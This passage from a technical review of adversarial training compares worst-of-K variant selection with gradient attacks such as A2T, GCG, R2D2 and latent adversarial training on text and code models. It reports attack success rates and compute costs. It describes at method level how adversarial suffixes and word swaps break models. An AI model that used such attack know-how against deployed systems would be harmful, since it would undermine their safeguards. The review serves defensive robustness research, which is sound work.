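The comparison favours gradient training in two ways. First, the test used the same attack as gradient training, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the two methods comparable against random edits. Second, gradient training used more computation. It needs a gradient for each of the eight edits and then a forward pass to score each completed program. This adds up to about 34 forward passes per update, compared with 10 for worst-of-8. The same 34 passes would be enough to train on the worst of 32 random edits, a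 setting the paper doesn't test.

Training on single edits also protected against longer attacks. On one Java dataset, five gradient-filled edits in a row lowered the ordinary recurrent model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but the gradient-trained model's only from 37.8 to 29.7. A developer may therefore not need to search during training for combinations of edits as long as those an attacker will use.

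These results are the best evidence that selecting from a few random candidates can beat random augmentation on discrete inputs. They transfer to language with the reservation that paraphrases aren't guaranteed to preserve the label. The program edits preserve behaviour by construction, so the search never selects a copy with the wrong label.

### A2T: using the gradient only to rank words

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) introduced A2T, short for "attacking to training", a training attack that uses the gradient only to rank words by importance. TextFooler finds the important words by deleting them one at a time and running the model after each deletion. A2T instead computes the gradient once and ranks each word by the gradient at its embedding. It then tries synonyms, starting with the most important word, and changes at most 10% of the words.

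In a timing test, TextFooler, a word-swap attack, took 17,268 seconds. Switching only its word ranking to gradients cut this by about half, to 8,760 seconds, as one would expect on texts where ranking takes most of the forward passes. A2T, which ranks by gradient and also uses a smaller model to check meaning, took 5,988 seconds.

The training procedure also saves time by attacking the model before each pass through the data instead of at every update, limiting each attack to 200 runs of the model, and attacking only part of the training set. Attacking more of the data did not reliably make the model more robust.

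For comparison, the paper trained models on about the same number of unselected copies. These came either from back-translation or from SSMBA, which hides some of the words and has a language model fill them in again. For BERT, the A2T attack then succeeded on the following percentages of texts:

| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9 | 20.9 | 25.4 | 53.3 |
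| SSMBA copies, unselected | 29.5 | 21.1 | 23.3 | 51.0 |
| Back-translated copies, unselected | 33.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 48.3 |
| A2T | 12.7 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 15.6 |

Unselected copies helped noticeably only on IMDB, while A2T helped on every dataset. This contrast exaggerates the value of searching, because only A2T, of the three methods, trained on the kind of swap used in the test. The paper lacks the right control, which would have been training on random synonym swaps from A2T's own list.

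A2T's protection also weakened when the attack changed. A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR, and the rate rose slightly on Yelp. TextFooler had looser rules and was allowed 5,000 runs of the model.

A second version of A2T took its replacement words from a masked language model instead of a synonym list. It lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 94.0% to 93.1% on IMDB and from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI, while the synonym version left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. The paper attributes the drop to replacement words that change the text's meaning, so that the original label is wrong for the altered copy.

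### Language models fine-tuned on 200 examples

*Small Data, Big Noise*, by Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), is the most direct recent comparison of worst-of-K with gradient training. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to answer questions, using only 200 training examples. They used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and keeps the rest fixed.

For the worst-of-K version, GPT-5.2 wrote variants of each example, under instructions to preserve the meaning and the answer but raise the loss. Training then ran the current model on all the variants and updated it on the one with the highest loss. For SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-5.2 wrote five variants per example before training, 1,000 in total, and the developers reused them throughout. For TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, it wrote ten new variants per example for every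 pass through the data, 32,000 in total. Developers can avoid much of this writing by storing the variants.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches for SQuAD and F1 for TweetQA. "Light random edits" means that, half of the time, an example was replaced with a stored copy with a few words changed at random.

| Model and task | Test text | Ordinary | Light random edits | FreeLB | Worst of K variants |
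|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SQuAD, K = 5 | Unaltered | 58.9 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| | Sound-alike words | 47.3 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SQuAD, K = 5 | Unaltered | 58.0 | 59.5 | 53.9 | 72.8 |
| | Keyboard typos | 47.4 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, TweetQA, K = 10 | Unaltered | 68.1 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 80.8 |
| | Deleted letters | 51.6 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 65.6 |

Worst-of-K beat FreeLB in all of these comparisons. It also beat SMART, another method that shifts embeddings along the gradient, wherever the researchers ran both.

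It is impossible to tell how much of this comes from choosing the worst variant, because no model was trained on a randomly chosen GPT-5.2 variant. The gains may come from the variants themselves, since any sensible variation could help a lot with only 200 examples. The Qwen model's results are consistent with this. Its score on unaltered questions rose by 15 points, and most of its lead over FreeLB on typos was already there on clean text. The drop from clean text to typos was 3.8 points with worst-of-K and 4.6 with FreeLB. *Hallucination-R1*'s fine-tuning test also has no model trained on randomly chosen variants, so it doesn't show how much choosing the worst one helps either.

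The tests were also mild, because they added random noise to the questions and did not search for damaging wordings. The published example of a GPT-5.2 variant consists mostly of typos, such as "camtpus" for "campus", so the training text may have looked much like the test text.

Cohen and colleagues also timed the methods on a separate classification task. An ordinary LoRA update took 116 milliseconds. An update with one gradient step on the embeddings took 163 milliseconds, or 1.4 times as long, and a worst-of-K update took 212, or 1.8 times as long. The formulas predict ratios of 2 for the gradient step and, if K was five as on SQuAD, 2.3 for worst-of-K. Worst-of-K was the slower of the two, as predicted, but both methods took less time than the formulas predict.

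A third version of their method tests whether a gradient works better on embeddings or on real text. It lists every way of making one typo of a given kind in the input, uses a single gradient to estimate which would raise the loss most, and trains on that one. The task was to classify how two words are related, with 1,000 training examples:

| Training | Unaltered | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
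|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Random noise on embeddings | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Gradient step on embeddings | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Gradient-chosen typos | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Shifting the embeddings barely helped with typos, whether the shift was random or followed the gradient, probably because a typo moves the input much further than the permitted shift. For example, deleting a letter from "card" turns one familiar token into two fragments, "c" and "rd". Training on real typos added 4 to 6 points and took only 5% more time than the gradient step on embeddings. The paper did not try randomly chosen typos, so the experiment shows that training on real text helps, but not whether using the gradient does.

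The evidence favoring real text is less clear for paraphrases, because Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing did better than training on real paraphrases for one of three models.

### Training against GCG and testing with random tokens

Training on GCG's output takes a lot of computation, so recent work on larger models mostly applies the gradient to internal representations instead. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on classifiers with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They tested every model with the two attacks that Howe and colleagues used, this time trying up to 500 random ten-token endings in one and running ten steps of GCG in the other. The GCG attack takes about 2.6 times as much computation as the random one.

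The methods differ in what the training attack changes:

- **R2D2** trains on real text. It keeps a pool of texts that GCG has altered and adds new ones in each round.
- **Continuous adversarial training** takes ten gradient steps on the input embeddings.
- **Latent adversarial training** takes eight gradient steps on the representation inside a middle layer.
- **The low-rank method**, the paper's own, also attacks a middle layer but freezes the model and trains only a small correction to its internal representation. It computes the attack on a copy of the model from which it has removed a quarter of the neurons in certain layers.

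The table shows the percentage of IMDB reviews on which each attack succeeded, from samples of 100, and the computation per training step for the Llama model:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | Qwen-2.5-3B, random | Qwen-2.5-3B, GCG | Operations per step (× 10¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 | 97 | 98 | 99 | – |
| R2D2 | 8 | 58 | 7 | 35 | 3,750 |
| Continuous | 1 | 8 | 3 | 35 | 185 |
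| Latent | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 167 |
| Low-rank | 5 | 15 | 38 | 26 | 140 |

On the undefended models, random tokens did nearly as well as GCG. After R2D2 training, random tokens broke Llama on 8% of reviews, while GCG broke it on 58%. This gap is much wider than the one between random and best-first search on word swaps. Although random search is a reasonable way to show that an ordinary model is fragile, it is a poor way to show that a defence works.

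The low-rank Qwen model is an exception, because random tokens broke it more often than GCG did. He and colleagues suspect that random endings push this model towards the label "positive" in a way that neither GCG nor the training attack exposed. This result is a good reason to include some random sampling in a test even when a stronger attack is available.

Latent training, which attacks the model's representations, was more robust than R2D2 on IMDB and used less than a twentieth of the compute per step. But R2D2 was much more robust on another task, in which Pythia-1.4B had to decide whether two passwords matched. The inputs were only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens changed a large part of the text. GCG broke the undefended model on 92% of inputs, the latent-trained model on 88% and the R2D2 model on 4%. Training on small shifts inside the model seems to prepare it poorly for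 large changes to the text, and a paraphrase can be a large change.

On the Llama model, the low-rank method trains less than 0.01% as many weights as latent training but uses only 16% less computation. Most of the computation goes to running the attack, which needs forward and backward passes through the model no matter how few weights the developer updates. LoRA's savings are limited in the same way for worst-of-K, because the K scoring passes take as much computation under LoRA as under full training.

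He and colleagues used random tokens only in testing, so their results don't show how a large model would fare if a developer trained it on the worst of K random texts. Cohen and colleagues trained that way but did not attack the resulting model. A proper comparison would train one model on the worst of 10 random rewordings and another on attacks found with three gradient steps, using the same data and computation for both. It would also train a control on unselected copies, then attack all three models with a search that none of them had trained on.

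Even that would test only the attacks someone thought to include. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that defences which had passed fixed tests failed against attackers who adapted their methods to the defence.
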